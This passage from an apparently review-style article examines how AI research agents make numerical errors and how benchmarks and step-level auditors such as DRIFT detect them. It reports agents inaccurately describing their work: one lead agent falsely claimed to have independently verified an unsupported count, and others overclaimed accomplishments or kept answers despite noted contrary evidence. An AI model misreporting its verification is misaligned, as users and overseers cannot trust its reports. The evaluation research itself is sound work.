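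*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have. It tested models on the same errors in their own earlier writing and in text from outside. The models often corrected an error in the outside text but missed it in their own. This blind spot averaged 64.5% on the benchmark's measure.

Inserting a short marker that usually introduces a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words contain no information about the subject, so the models must already have been able to correct many of the errors. The result may not apply to current agents because, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) points out, the 64.5% comes from 14 open non-reasoning models.

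An agent may also need a reason to check a value. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Unlike an error message, a plausible number gives the agent no particular reason to recall a constraint.

### Does training discourage checking?

Trehan and Chopra suspect that training is partly to blame. They argue that it rewards models for being agreeable and helpful, which could bias the models towards optimistic readings of their own results. They did no training experiments, so this is conjecture. Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that training needs to change, but they didn't test whether different training would help.

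*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It tracked models through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for results that could be checked automatically, such as a correct mathematics answer. The models got better at judging answers by the final result alone, but could get worse at checking the full reasoning. This fits the idea that rewarding only the final answer neglects the steps before it. In mathematics and coding, however, checking the reasoning still worked better than checking only the answer. The study didn't test whether models compare looked-up figures with known facts.

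Agents still check their work after training, at least on command-line tasks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents tried to verify a finished solution 99.5% of the time. When a check indicated an error, it was right 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents fixed only 49% of the ones the checks caught. Agents may check numerical estimates less often, because an estimate rarely comes with a test they can run.

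### Noticing a conflict and carrying on

Agents sometimes describe a conflict and keep their answer anyway, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the hydrogen atoms. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude Code agent data from simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54 but reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler. The study's test missed the mistake because the linear law predicted new data well enough to pass. The study is small and unfinished, with 22 of its 60 planned runs graded.

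Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, on 18 multiple-choice questions about data from individual cells. They edited the data files to remove the evidence for the correct answer or to support a different one. With the evidence removed, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. One agent noted that the gene it needed was missing from the data, then chose that gene as the only option left. When the data supported a different answer, agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

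The models' prior knowledge seems to compete with the data. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes that the models couldn't recognise. The share of runs that followed the altered data rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents were able to analyse the data. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so not all of them had explained one away.

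An estimator also needs prior knowledge to reject a bad source. An agent that always followed its data would accept the International Renewable Energy Agency's mistaken figure for concrete. When a source contradicts the model's knowledge, the agent should report the conflict and look for more evidence.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes simpler failures, in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then tried to go that way. Dip and colleagues found that agents often reported a count even after being warned that the count had failed a check. These cases show that agents can notice a conflict without acting on it, but the reason is still conjecture. The reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produced its answer, so an agent that cites simplicity may only be justifying a choice it would have made anyway.

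### How much do poor prompts and tools explain?

Another view is that agents look careless mainly because people give them poor instructions and tools. CMBAgent's results on the CAMB tasks support this. Without the documentation, its average score fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and about 47% of runs used roughly the right settings but produced a wrong curve.

The documentation prevented many mistakes, but there is little sign that it helped the agent notice the ones it still made. The agent had the documentation when it made the error of a factor of 100,000, but the documentation didn't explain the convention for that output, and the agent didn't question the result.

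Some tools give an agent almost no chance to recover from a failed search. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 runs ended with an empty search result. The agent tried another search term in only 11 of those runs, and none found anything. Agents tried terms such as "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service accepted only terms from a list it had never shown them. Most answers were suitably cautious, but 28% wrongly implied, without any caveat, that there was nothing to find.

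Agents also tend to assume they must give a number. When Dip and colleagues told agents they could answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% on average across seven open models. The remaining error rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models, and the permission had no effect unless a check had also shown that something was wrong. In Zhang and Li's study, adding an "insufficient data" option more than halved the credit agents got for the original answer after the evidence for it was gone, but it didn't help when the data supported a different answer.

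Automatic checks of the outcome can make up for a careless model. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that these checks reduced false claims about what an agent had accomplished, but made no difference with a GPT model, which was already more cautious in its reports.

Ríos-García and colleagues think that better software around the model won't solve the problem. In their analysis of what predicted success, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, compared with 1.5% for the software that runs the agent's loop and 0.1% for the level of detail in the tool descriptions. They also started agents partway through a successful run. One or two correct steps were enough to help on routine tasks, but on harder ones the agents improved only when they started near the end.

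However, the percentages depend on what the researchers varied. They compared three models that differed widely in ability, but only two simple kinds of loop. Even the shortest tool descriptions said what each tool did, whereas CMBAgent without documentation had to guess how to use CAMB. It is also unclear how the results apply to newer systems. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* notes that agents built on reasoning models had not yet been tested, although GPT-OSS-120B does generate some reasoning. A loop that automatically checked each value against a known total or limit might matter much more than the 1.5% suggests, but the study didn't include one.

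## What do scores on the final answer reveal, and what do they miss?

To grade an estimate, an evaluator needs a reference answer and a rule for how much credit to give an answer that differs from it. Neither is straightforward, because the reference is often an estimate too, and even a good answer rarely matches it exactly.

### How close is close enough?

Exact match, the strictest rule, works for a published count, but an estimate that is 2% off scores zero, the same as a wild guess. A percentage tolerance accepts any answer within, say, 5% of the reference, which allows for rounding and small differences between sources, but all answers outside that limit score the same. Ranking those answers by percentage error doesn't help much, because an estimate of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but any amount too high. An estimate near zero would therefore rank above one that is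 2.5 times the true value.

Log-scaled credit treats ten times too high and ten times too low as equally bad. Kalyan and colleagues adapted theirs for REALFP, their collection of real-world Fermi problems, from the Science Olympiad. Contestants there get full points for the right order of magnitude and lose a third for each order of magnitude they are off. The REALFP version is continuous:

score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate ÷ reference)| ÷ 3)

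For an answer six times too low, the logarithm is −0.78, so the score is 1 − 0.78 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.74. An answer that is off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores zero. Without some such limit, a few absurd answers would distort the average. Fortuna and Bertalanič capped errors at five orders of magnitude, and the largest they recorded on these questions was 142.

They also used a simpler test, which counts an answer as right to the order of magnitude if it is too high or too low by a factor of at most about 3.2 (a log error of at most 0.5).

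| Answer ÷ reference | Exact match | Within 5% | Within a factor of 3.2 | REALFP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.03 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best scoring rule depends on what the number will be used for. The weather-forecasting agent that divided by the wrong number of grid points reported an error 1.41 times the correct value. REALFP's formula would give that answer a score of 0.95, even though the task required an accurate figure and the agent's was useless.

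None of these rules scores the inputs. Suppose the right calculation is 100 × 20 = 2,000 and an agent computes 500 × 4 instead. Both inputs are wrong by a factor of five, but the errors cancel, so the answer gets full marks under every rule in the table.

### REALFP in 2021 and 2026

The 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Kalyan and colleagues' T5 model scored 0.21, and a small neural network that predicted a number from the question's text scored 0.32. Answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22, so a system can get about a fifth of the credit without using the question at all.

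T5's direct answers were therefore no better than giving the same answer to every question. When T5 instead broke each question into steps written as a program, and software did the calculation, the answers scored at most 0.04, although most of the programs ran. When T5 was also given the annotators' facts, the computed answers reached 0.36.

In May 2026, Sentinel reran 557 of the questions on an unnamed frontier model and asked it to show its reasoning. The median score was 0.737, and the mean was lower, at 0.606, because some answers were much worse than the rest. A score of 0.737 means the answer was off by a factor of about six, so half the answers were at least that close. The Grand Canyon answer, with its sixfold error, would have scored 0.74 by this formula, close to the model's median in the rerun.

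### Do longer solutions score worse?

If errors build up from step to step, questions with longer solutions should get lower scores. Sentinel's results show almost no difference.

| Steps in the reference solution | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 386 | 0.608 |
| 3 or 4 | 122 | 0.599 |
| 5 or more | 49 | 0.602 |

If every step added an independent error of the same typical size, going from two steps to five would lower the mean score from about 0.61, the score for the short solutions, to about 0.45. This rough estimate assumes that log errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. A standard deviation of 1.5 reproduces the short solutions' score, and the extra steps would multiply that standard deviation by √2.5, to about 2.4.

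Forty-nine questions are enough to cast doubt on a drop that steep. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the 95% margin of error on a mean of 0.6 from 49 questions can't be much more than 0.14, and is probably closer to 0.10. But a smaller drop of 0.05 or even 0.1 could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small.

Wrong reference answers are unlikely to hide a steep decline in scores from shallow to deep questions. If they were spread evenly over the questions, they would shrink the gap in scores only in proportion to their number. But longer reference solutions contain more of the annotators' guesses, so they are probably wrong more often. This would lower the scores on deep questions and exaggerate the decline. Wrong answers could hide a steep decline only if they were concentrated among the short solutions.

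A better explanation may be that the number of steps is a poor measure of how much can go wrong. The count comes from the annotators' solution, but the model may have taken a shorter route or remembered the answer. Some steps, such as multiplying by the seven days in a week, also carry no risk. If one badly misjudged factor causes most of the error in a typical answer, a few extra easy steps will barely change the score.

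The rerun is evidence that errors don't grow steadily with every step, at least for a model answering questions like these. It is much weaker evidence about research agents, which can pick up a wrong definition or a bad source each time they look something up.

Scores depended far more on the size of the answer than on the length of the solution. The mean score was 0.671 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.530 for those above a billion, and 0.391 for the 53 answers below 1. This fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's results, in which models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Unconverted units may also lower scores. The dataset uses SI units, so a correct answer of 5 grams scores zero against a reference of 0.005 kilograms if nobody converts it.

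### When the reference answer is wrong

One REALFP question asks how many cigarettes people have smoked throughout history. The reference solution multiplies annual sales of 6.9 trillion by the 157 years since cigarettes first went on sale, which gives 1.08 × 10¹⁵. This wrongly assumes that annual sales have been constant since the 1860s. If sales had instead grown steadily from zero, the true total would be half as large, and a model that gave this more accurate answer would lose 0.10 from its score.

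Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' facts are not always accurate, and describe each solution as one possible way to approach the problem. The formula gives the same low score whether the cause is the model's reasoning, a wrong reference, an ambiguous question, or a slip in arithmetic, structure or units, and Sentinel asks reviewers to decide which it was.

Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for bad reference answers by flagging questions where their models roughly agreed with one another but differed from the reference by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32. They flagged 29 of 529 questions (5.5%). Four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

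This method can miss faulty references and flag correct ones. A reference that is wrong by a factor of 20 would pass, although it would reduce a perfect answer's score to 0.57. Because the models often make the same mistakes, their agreement on a wrong answer may sometimes count against a correct reference.

The flagged questions can explain only a small part of the 2026 model's lost credit. A model that answered all of them correctly would lose between half a point and a full point on each, which would lower its mean by 0.03 to 0.06, whereas the model in the rerun lost 0.39. Faulty references matter more for individual questions, because a reviewer who trusted the score might look for a mistake that isn't there.

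Reference answers can also be too coarse. The Science Olympiad answers used in FermiEval record only a power of ten. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that an exactly correct answer can then look almost ten times too high. If the true value is 9 million and the answer key lists 10⁶, the right answer would score only 0.68 on REALFP's formula.

### Scoring a whole range

When an agent gives a range or a probability distribution, evaluators can also grade its uncertainty. Bias is how far the middle of the distribution lies from the reference, and in which direction. Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is. Coverage is how often the stated ranges contain the reference, so evaluators need many questions to measure it.

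An agent could get perfect coverage by always answering "between zero and a trillion trillion", or perfect sharpness by always giving a single number. A useful score therefore has to reward ranges that are narrow and also contain the answer. The Winkler score, which *LLMs are Overconfident* uses, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses

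Here α is the stated chance of a miss (0.1 for a 90% range), and lower scores are better. In orders of magnitude, the model's 90% range for the Grand Canyon (0.00024 to 0.00088) is 0.56 wide and misses the reference by about 0.50, so its score is 0.56 + 20 × 0.50 ≈ 10.6. A range from 0.0001 to 0.01 is much wider but contains the reference, so its score would be just its width, 2.

The same study shows why coverage alone can mislead. At the 90% level, building ranges from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities raised coverage to 85%, but the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, probably because many of the new ranges were too wide.

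Sentinel's *Questions* (2026), the source of the Grand Canyon example, compares the model's whole distribution with the reference distribution using the Cramér distance on a log scale, which is zero when the two are identical. One way to calculate it starts with the average gap between the natural logarithms of a value drawn from each distribution, which is about 1.78 here. Subtracting half the average gap between two draws from the model's distribution (0.22) and half the average gap between two draws from the reference distribution (0.05) gives the published score of 1.51.

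The published diagnostics show what kind of error this was:

- The log bias is −1.78, also in natural logarithms, so the model's central estimate was about six times too low.
- The sharpness is 0.40, which means that the 90% range extended only a factor of 1.9 either side of the centre.
- The share of the model's distribution that lay below the reference is 1.00, so the model gave almost no chance to a value as high as the right one.

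The main problem was the central estimate rather than the width of the range. Centring the original distribution on the reference would have improved the score from 1.51 to about 0.05, while doubling the spread would have improved it only to about 1.29.

But you can't tell from the diagnostics which input was wrong. They would look much the same if the model had estimated the concrete correctly and overestimated the canyon's size by a factor of six.

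### Deep Research Bench and its frozen web

Web agents are also harder to evaluate because the web changes. A total can go out of date, or someone can publish the answer to a question that used to require a calculation. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by storing a large collection of pages for each task. When an agent searches, software runs a live search, removes any page that is in neither the stored collection nor a public web archive, and gives the agent saved copies of the rest.

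The original benchmark, from May 2025, had 89 tasks in eight categories, and skilled people worked out the answers. Two of the categories are especially relevant to numerical estimates.

Find Number has 18 tasks, such as finding the total number of recalls of a class of medical devices. These are difficult because the web often has credible-looking figures that are out of date or use a slightly different definition. To earn the point for a task, an agent must give the right number, quote a supporting passage, and use a source at least as reliable as the evaluators' own. These requirements guard against lucky guesses better than checking the number alone.

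Derive Number has 10 tasks in which the agent has to calculate a figure that is unlikely to be published anywhere. In one, the agent must work out how many months passed between the release of PaLM 540B, a Google language model, and the first release of an openly available model that beat it on a standard test. The agent has to identify that model and then find both release dates. The instructions forbid estimating or guessing inputs, so these are exact multi-step calculations, not Fermi problems. Answers get full credit or none, though some tasks accept any answer within a range.

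Bosse and colleagues expect deriving a number to be much harder than finding one, because each term requires a separate search that can fail. The benchmark can't test this because, as they warn, its Derive Number and Find Number tasks are too different to compare. A fair test would make each input of a Derive Number task a separate Find Number task.

The best agent, built on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.51 out of 1 across all the categories on the live web. The researchers guessed that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some reference answers are subjective or wrong and language models do part of the grading. Without tools, the models could hardly ever produce a correct Derive Number answer from memory, so a correct answer in that category is fairly good evidence of successful research.

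The frozen web may make some tasks too easy. The researchers point out that they can predict which pages lead to the right answer and store them, but can't foresee every page that might lead to a wrong one. For instance, if the stored pages for the concrete question left out the International Renewable Energy Agency's page, that page could not mislead the agent.

### Reading the run records automatically

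Bosse and colleagues also tried to find out why agents failed. They listed about 15 kinds of failure and used o3 to look for them in the run records of six models. When asked to list any problems in a whole record, o3 produced many false alarms and missed most of the real failures. It was much more accurate when asked about one kind of failure at one step, but this cost more, so they could check only 16 to 32 records per model.

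The researchers trusted the results for only three kinds of failure: making up information in a tool call, repeating an earlier call, and forgetting something the agent had already found. Together these explained about a tenth of the variation in scores. Forgetting was the strongest predictor, but they note that this doesn't show it caused the failures. To test that, they would have to correct the mistake partway through a run and let the agent continue.

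Besides those three failures, the researchers' list included mistaken reasoning and uncritical use of poor sources, which are the most relevant to estimates, but the automatic labels for these were not reliable enough to report. When the researchers read records themselves, they saw Gemini 2.5 Pro take the wrong economic statistic from a document that also contained the right one. They also found that agents didn't cross-check sources or test whether an answer made sense unless told to.

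The benchmark has since grown to 169 tasks. FutureSearch (2026), the company behind it, updated the leaderboard in June. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.553, followed closely by Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The newer Opus 4.8 scored lower, at 0.502, with the same effort setting. The overall score can't show whether Opus 4.8 found worse numbers, stopped searching too early or lost points in a category that doesn't involve numbers.

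The strongest recent models appear only on the company's newer forecasting benchmark, Bench to the Future 3. It includes 371 questions with numerical answers, and agents give a full probability distribution for each. The scoring rule gives more credit for probability placed near the outcome than far from it, and lower scores are better. On these questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.128 and GPT-6 Astra, at low effort, scored 0.130. The difference is well within the margin of error.

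Forecasting avoids some of the trouble with reference answers, because events supply the answers. But some models have more recent training data than others, which may help them search, and the company can't rule out that this gave Opus 5 an advantage. The future is also uncertain, so an agent can score poorly on a forecast without having made a mistake in its calculation.

### What a report rubric can check

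Deep research products usually return a long report in which a number may be one claim among dozens. Evaluators often grade such reports with a rubric, which lists what a good report should contain or avoid. A person or a language model checks the report against each item.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINDER, December 2025 | 100 | 419 | Experts, with a language model refining the lists |
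| DRACO, February 2026 | 100 | 3,934 | Experts, with help from a language model |
| ResearchRubrics, 2026 | 101 | 2,593 | Experts only |

*DRACO* (2026), which the search company Perplexity built from its users' requests, comes closest to checking numbers. About half of its 39 criteria per task concern factual accuracy, and finance tasks have nearly 28 factual criteria each. The judge can catch an error in an intermediate value if an expert has included that value in the rubric.

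However, the expert has to foresee which values reports will include. Suppose a rubric for the Grand Canyon question requires a fraction of 0.2 to 0.4%, the canyon's official volume, a source for concrete production and a clear explanation. A report that used the renewable energy agency's figure would fail the first requirement but meet the other three. Adding a requirement for "about 12 billion cubic metres of concrete a year" would show where the mistake was. But a report that instead compared the mass of the world's concrete with the 10 trillion tonnes needed to fill the canyon could be just as good without ever stating that volume, and it would lose a point for using a different method.

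A wrong number can also have little effect on the total score. If all 39 criteria carried equal weight, a report that got only the main estimate wrong would score 97%. *DRACO* weights criteria differently, so the error could lower the score more, but the total still combines accuracy with other qualities. Perplexity's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 90% for presentation and 68% for factual accuracy.

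Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ResearchRubrics* that even the leading agents met less than 68% of the rubric criteria on average. They attribute this to missed context and poor reasoning about the sources. But their rubrics grade the outcome, so a low score for reasoning reflects the reasoning written in the report. That reasoning may differ from the calculation the agent ran, as it did in the Grand Canyon response.

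Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of earlier benchmarks in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the paper that introduced FINDER. They argue that a final report doesn't adequately reflect an agent's reasoning and searching. They sorted the failures of several agents into 14 types. Unsupported content made to look professional accounted for 19% of failures, and failure to cross-check important or conflicting information for 9%. These categories cover all kinds of content, so the percentages don't measure how often a number was wrong or unchecked.

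Their results also show how much the choice of criteria matters, since a report can cover everything on the checklist while citing sources that don't support its figures. MiroFlow, an open-source agent tested in English, passed 72% of the checklist items, more than any other system, but only 23% of its citations were accurate.

Scores also depend on the judge. When three language models graded the same reports for *DRACO*, Perplexity's agent got 70.5% from Gemini 3 Pro, 50.4% from GPT-5.2 and 75.5% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept the same order, but Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 agent swapped places. Partial credit can also change a score. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, one report gets 5 points when the judge can only mark each criterion as met or unmet, but 3 when the judge can also mark a fault as partly present.

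### Why grade only the answer?

Grading the final number takes little work once someone has written a reference answer, because a line of code can then score any number of attempts. ResearchRubrics, by contrast, took more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 prompts, and a judge has to go through the criteria again for every new report.

Scoring the final answer also lets evaluators compare very different systems. REALFP's formula could score a constant guess, a small trained model in 2021 and a frontier model in 2026 on the same scale. Evaluators don't need the run record, so they can score an agent even if the company selling it doesn't show all of its steps.

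Most importantly, final-answer scoring doesn't penalise an unusual method. An agent shouldn't lose credit because its intermediate values don't appear in someone else's solution. An error in any step can also lower the score, even if nobody thought to check for it.

Errors that cancel by luck are less of a problem over hundreds of questions than in a single answer. An agent whose inputs are often wrong by a factor of five will sometimes get full marks, but it usually won't, which will lower its average. A buyer choosing between two agents may need only the average. The average is much less help in deciding whether to trust a particular estimate, because an agent with a good average can still make a serious error in that estimate, and even a correct answer can come from faulty steps.

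Evaluators can get more information from final answers by asking related questions. For the Grand Canyon, they could ask for the annual volume of concrete, the volume of the canyon and the fraction filled, each in a new session. If a model gave a good canyon volume but far too little concrete, they could identify the likely source of its error without reading its reasoning. But the model might have used different figures in its original estimate, so they would still need to see that calculation to be sure.

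## What do evaluations that examine each step reveal, and what do they miss?

Step-level scoring grades a run's intermediate values or recorded stages, alongside the final answer or instead of it. It can show which step made an estimate wrong and reveal mistakes in runs that ended with the right answer.

### Right answers with faulty steps

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 hard research questions. Each model ran in two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, which gave 2,790 run records. Most of the questions have a short, checkable answer, so they are closer to difficult lookups than to Fermi estimates.

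A raw record is full of retries, usage logs and repeated messages, so the researchers divided each one into segments, each with a single immediate aim, such as finding a page or comparing two candidates. A new segment begins when the agent changes what it is looking for, which candidates or period it is considering, or what it is checking. Only rewording a search does not start a new segment.

Two language models then proposed segments that might contain errors. Two experts, from a pool of seven, checked the proposals against the whole record and changed or added labels where necessary. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on this. They labelled a segment as an error if it introduced, relied on or passed along a wrong, unsupported or premature judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later fixed did not count.

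The experts found at least one error in 1,890 of the 2,790 runs (68%), including 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. These figures imply that about half of the runs failed, and that about 500 of the runs with an error (27%) still ended with the right answer. Scoring only the final answer would have given those 500 runs full marks.

In one of them, the task was to find an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A sub-agent reported a historian with exactly seven, but the record contained no searches supporting that count, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The lead agent accepted the count and wrote that it had independently verified everything. It named the right essay, but if the user had wanted the number of talks, it would have given an unsupported figure and falsely claimed to have verified it.

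### Where do the errors occur?

The experts also labelled each segment with one of eight stages. They found errors in 2.9% of retrieval segments, compared with 60.5% of decision segments and 51.8% of the segments that produced the final answer. Wang and colleagues describe the error rate for computation as "relatively high", although computation segments were much rarer than searches. They conclude that many failures come from how agents check, combine and commit to information rather than from searching.

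Much of this pattern comes from how an error is defined. A search rarely commits the agent to anything, so if the agent opens the wrong page, the later segment in which it accepts the page's figure is the one labeled as an error. A run that submits a wrong answer will also almost always have a faulty final segment. Since about half of the runs failed, that alone would put the error rate for final segments near 50%.

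In almost half of the failed DeepSynth runs that two annotators read, the agent never reached the right source, or the right part of it. The 2.9% therefore doesn't mean that agents usually find the right page.

Each error segment also has one of 18 fault labels, which include calculation errors, wrong aggregation and missed checks. Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with a missed check were more likely to fail than runs with a gap in the evidence. This fits the idea that plausibility checks matter, though the labelling may exaggerate how much. An expert who knows the right answer will notice a missing check that would have caught the mistake, but is less likely to notice the many that would have found nothing.

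The mix of faults depends on the questions. Errors in processing information (extracting, calculating and aggregating) made up more of the first errors on GAIA than on the other two benchmarks that supplied questions. Some lists of faults leave out numerical errors. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into 18 types, none of which is a calculation error, and the agents it tested could only search and open pages.

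Combining several sources seems riskier than reading one. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets agents copied from single pages were faulty, compared with 62% of the sampled sentences an agent wrote when summarising all the pages returned by a search. These faults include missing citations as well as unsupported statements, so only some would make a number wrong.

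### Do early errors reach the report?

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, searched the full run records of six research agents, from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce, for unsupported claims. They used 100 questions. They chose 75 because two other agents had produced many unsupported or misdirected steps on them, and made each of the other 25 by altering a detail of an answerable question so that it became impossible to answer.

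Their software split each record into single claims and planned actions, then compared the claims with the pages the agent had retrieved. Depending on the agent, 10 to 15% of claims had no support in any of those pages, and another 7 to 21% cited a page that did not support them.

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which early unsupported claims cause later errors. The main evidence for this is that, for Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. But in the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2 to 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier unsupported claim.

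Chance could produce almost the same figure. Suppose two errors fall at random points in a run and the software links the later one to the earlier one. The earlier error will be in the first third unless both fall in the last two thirds, so the probability that it is in the first third is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or 56%. The software also links two claims when one logically implies the other, so it may treat a repeated mistake as one error causing another. Early errors may still be especially harmful, but this result is weak evidence that they are.

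Hirsch and colleagues avoid part of the problem by testing each agent's output only against what that agent received. If a sub-agent passes on a false figure and the lead agent reports it faithfully, the lead agent has made no new mistake. DeepSynth's step scores compare every step with the correct value, regardless of the step's input, so they don't distinguish new mistakes from inherited ones.

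The agents that wrote research notes in AI-Q made a mistake in 71% of the sampled sentences. But the lead agent, which wrote the final reports, introduced 85% of the errors in them, partly because much of what the earlier agents write never reaches the report. About 31% of the lead agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were faulty citations.

These percentages are approximate because the study covers only 20 tasks, and its automatic judge agreed with people on 76% of the 50 sentences that both labelled.

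### Can software find the first error?

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called TELBench from 1,000 of their labelled records, which average 12 segments each. It tests whether an automatic auditor can identify the faulty segments when given only the question and the record, not the correct answer.

They also built an auditor, DRIFT, which keeps track of claims instead of judging each segment separately. It works in three stages:

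1. A language model reads the whole record and makes a ledger of the claims that matter to the answer. For each claim, it notes where the claim first appears, where later work starts to depend on it and which segments use it.
2. The model looks for evidence in the record and classifies the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Specialised prompts then examine doubtful claims, including one for computations.
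3. The model traces what depends on each doubtful claim. It marks the segments that commit to the claim, reuse it or put it in the answer, but ignores claims that the agent only considered and dropped.

In the essay case, the ledger would contain the claim that the historian had given seven talks. DRIFT would find no support for that claim and would mark three segments: the sub-agent's report, the lead agent's acceptance of it, and the final answer. With three of the four models below, DRIFT marked exactly those segments.

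The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the segments that each auditor marked, and shows how often it found the first error.

| Model used as auditor | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error found, plain prompt | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
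| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT roughly doubled the overall score but missed the first error at least 75% of the time. On the 400 hardest records, it found the first error only 7 to 12% of the time, while picking one of 12 segments at random would succeed about 8% of the time. General-purpose coding agents reached at most 17.5% on the whole benchmark. Larger Qwen models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

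A question about snooker shows why the first error is hard to find. The agent had to identify a match from several clues, one of which was the year the loser turned professional. It chose a match in its first segment, then much later used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser. Most auditors without DRIFT marked only this mix-up, which directly contradicts the question, while the experts traced the error to the choice of match.

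Someone auditing a numerical estimate would face the same difficulty. A share of 122% is easy to spot, but the cause may be a definition that the agent accepted twenty steps earlier and never mentioned again.

Part of DRIFT's advantage may come from its instructions. The plain prompt included instructions to prefer a short list of errors and to return an empty list if the model found none. But every record in TELBench contains an error, so an empty list is always wrong. The benchmark also can't be used to measure how often DRIFT would report errors in a run that has none. That matters because the experts found no errors in about a third of the original 2,790 runs.

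### Did the program compute what the user asked for?

An audit of claims may accept a calculation because the program ran and the report quotes its output correctly. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) instead test whether the program carried out the calculation the user requested.

Suppose an analyst asks in which region the average active customer brought in the most revenue last quarter, not counting trial accounts. An agent might compute total revenue instead of the average, include the trial accounts, or use the calendar quarter instead of the company's fiscal quarter. It could still name the right region, because the region with the highest total may also have the highest average, but the same mistake could produce a wrong answer next quarter.

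Dutta and Moharir gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 questions about databases and compared its queries with reference queries. Their software checked whether each query ran and whether it used the right tables, joins, filters, groups and aggregations. They tried three kinds of prompt, which had the model write the query directly, write a short summary of the planned operations first, or fill in a structured plan called an execution contract.

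| Prompt | Right answers out of 100 | Right answers whose query failed the check | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 (55%) | 32–77% |
| Summary first | 22 | 13 (59%) | 36–79% |
| Contract first | 24 | 11 (46%) | 26–67% |

About half of the right answers therefore came from queries that failed the check, though the intervals are too wide to rank the prompts. Some of those queries may still have been valid. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the software can reject a valid query if it can't establish that the query is equivalent to the reference. For example, a query can compute an average with the built-in function or by dividing a sum by a count, two different operations that normally give the same number.

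Passing the check was also a poor predictor of whether an answer was right. Across the three conditions, 122 queries passed, and 31 of them (25%) gave the right answer. Another 127 ran but failed the check, and 35 of them (28%) were right. If the check measured faithful computation well, the queries that passed should have been right far more often than those that failed.

This could happen because a query has the right kind of filter but the wrong value, because it returns an extra column that makes a good answer count as wrong, or because the reference query reflects only one reading of an ambiguous question. Whatever the reason, the study supports its general point, that a right answer doesn't prove the calculation was right, better than it supports the figure of about half.

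### More than one valid route

A checklist of steps has a similar weakness when there are several good ways to reach an answer. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on how closely they follow a recommended procedure. For one question, agents must work out how many points the Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular race. The checklist has 12 items, such as searching for the race calendar, naming the five drivers and using code to add their points.

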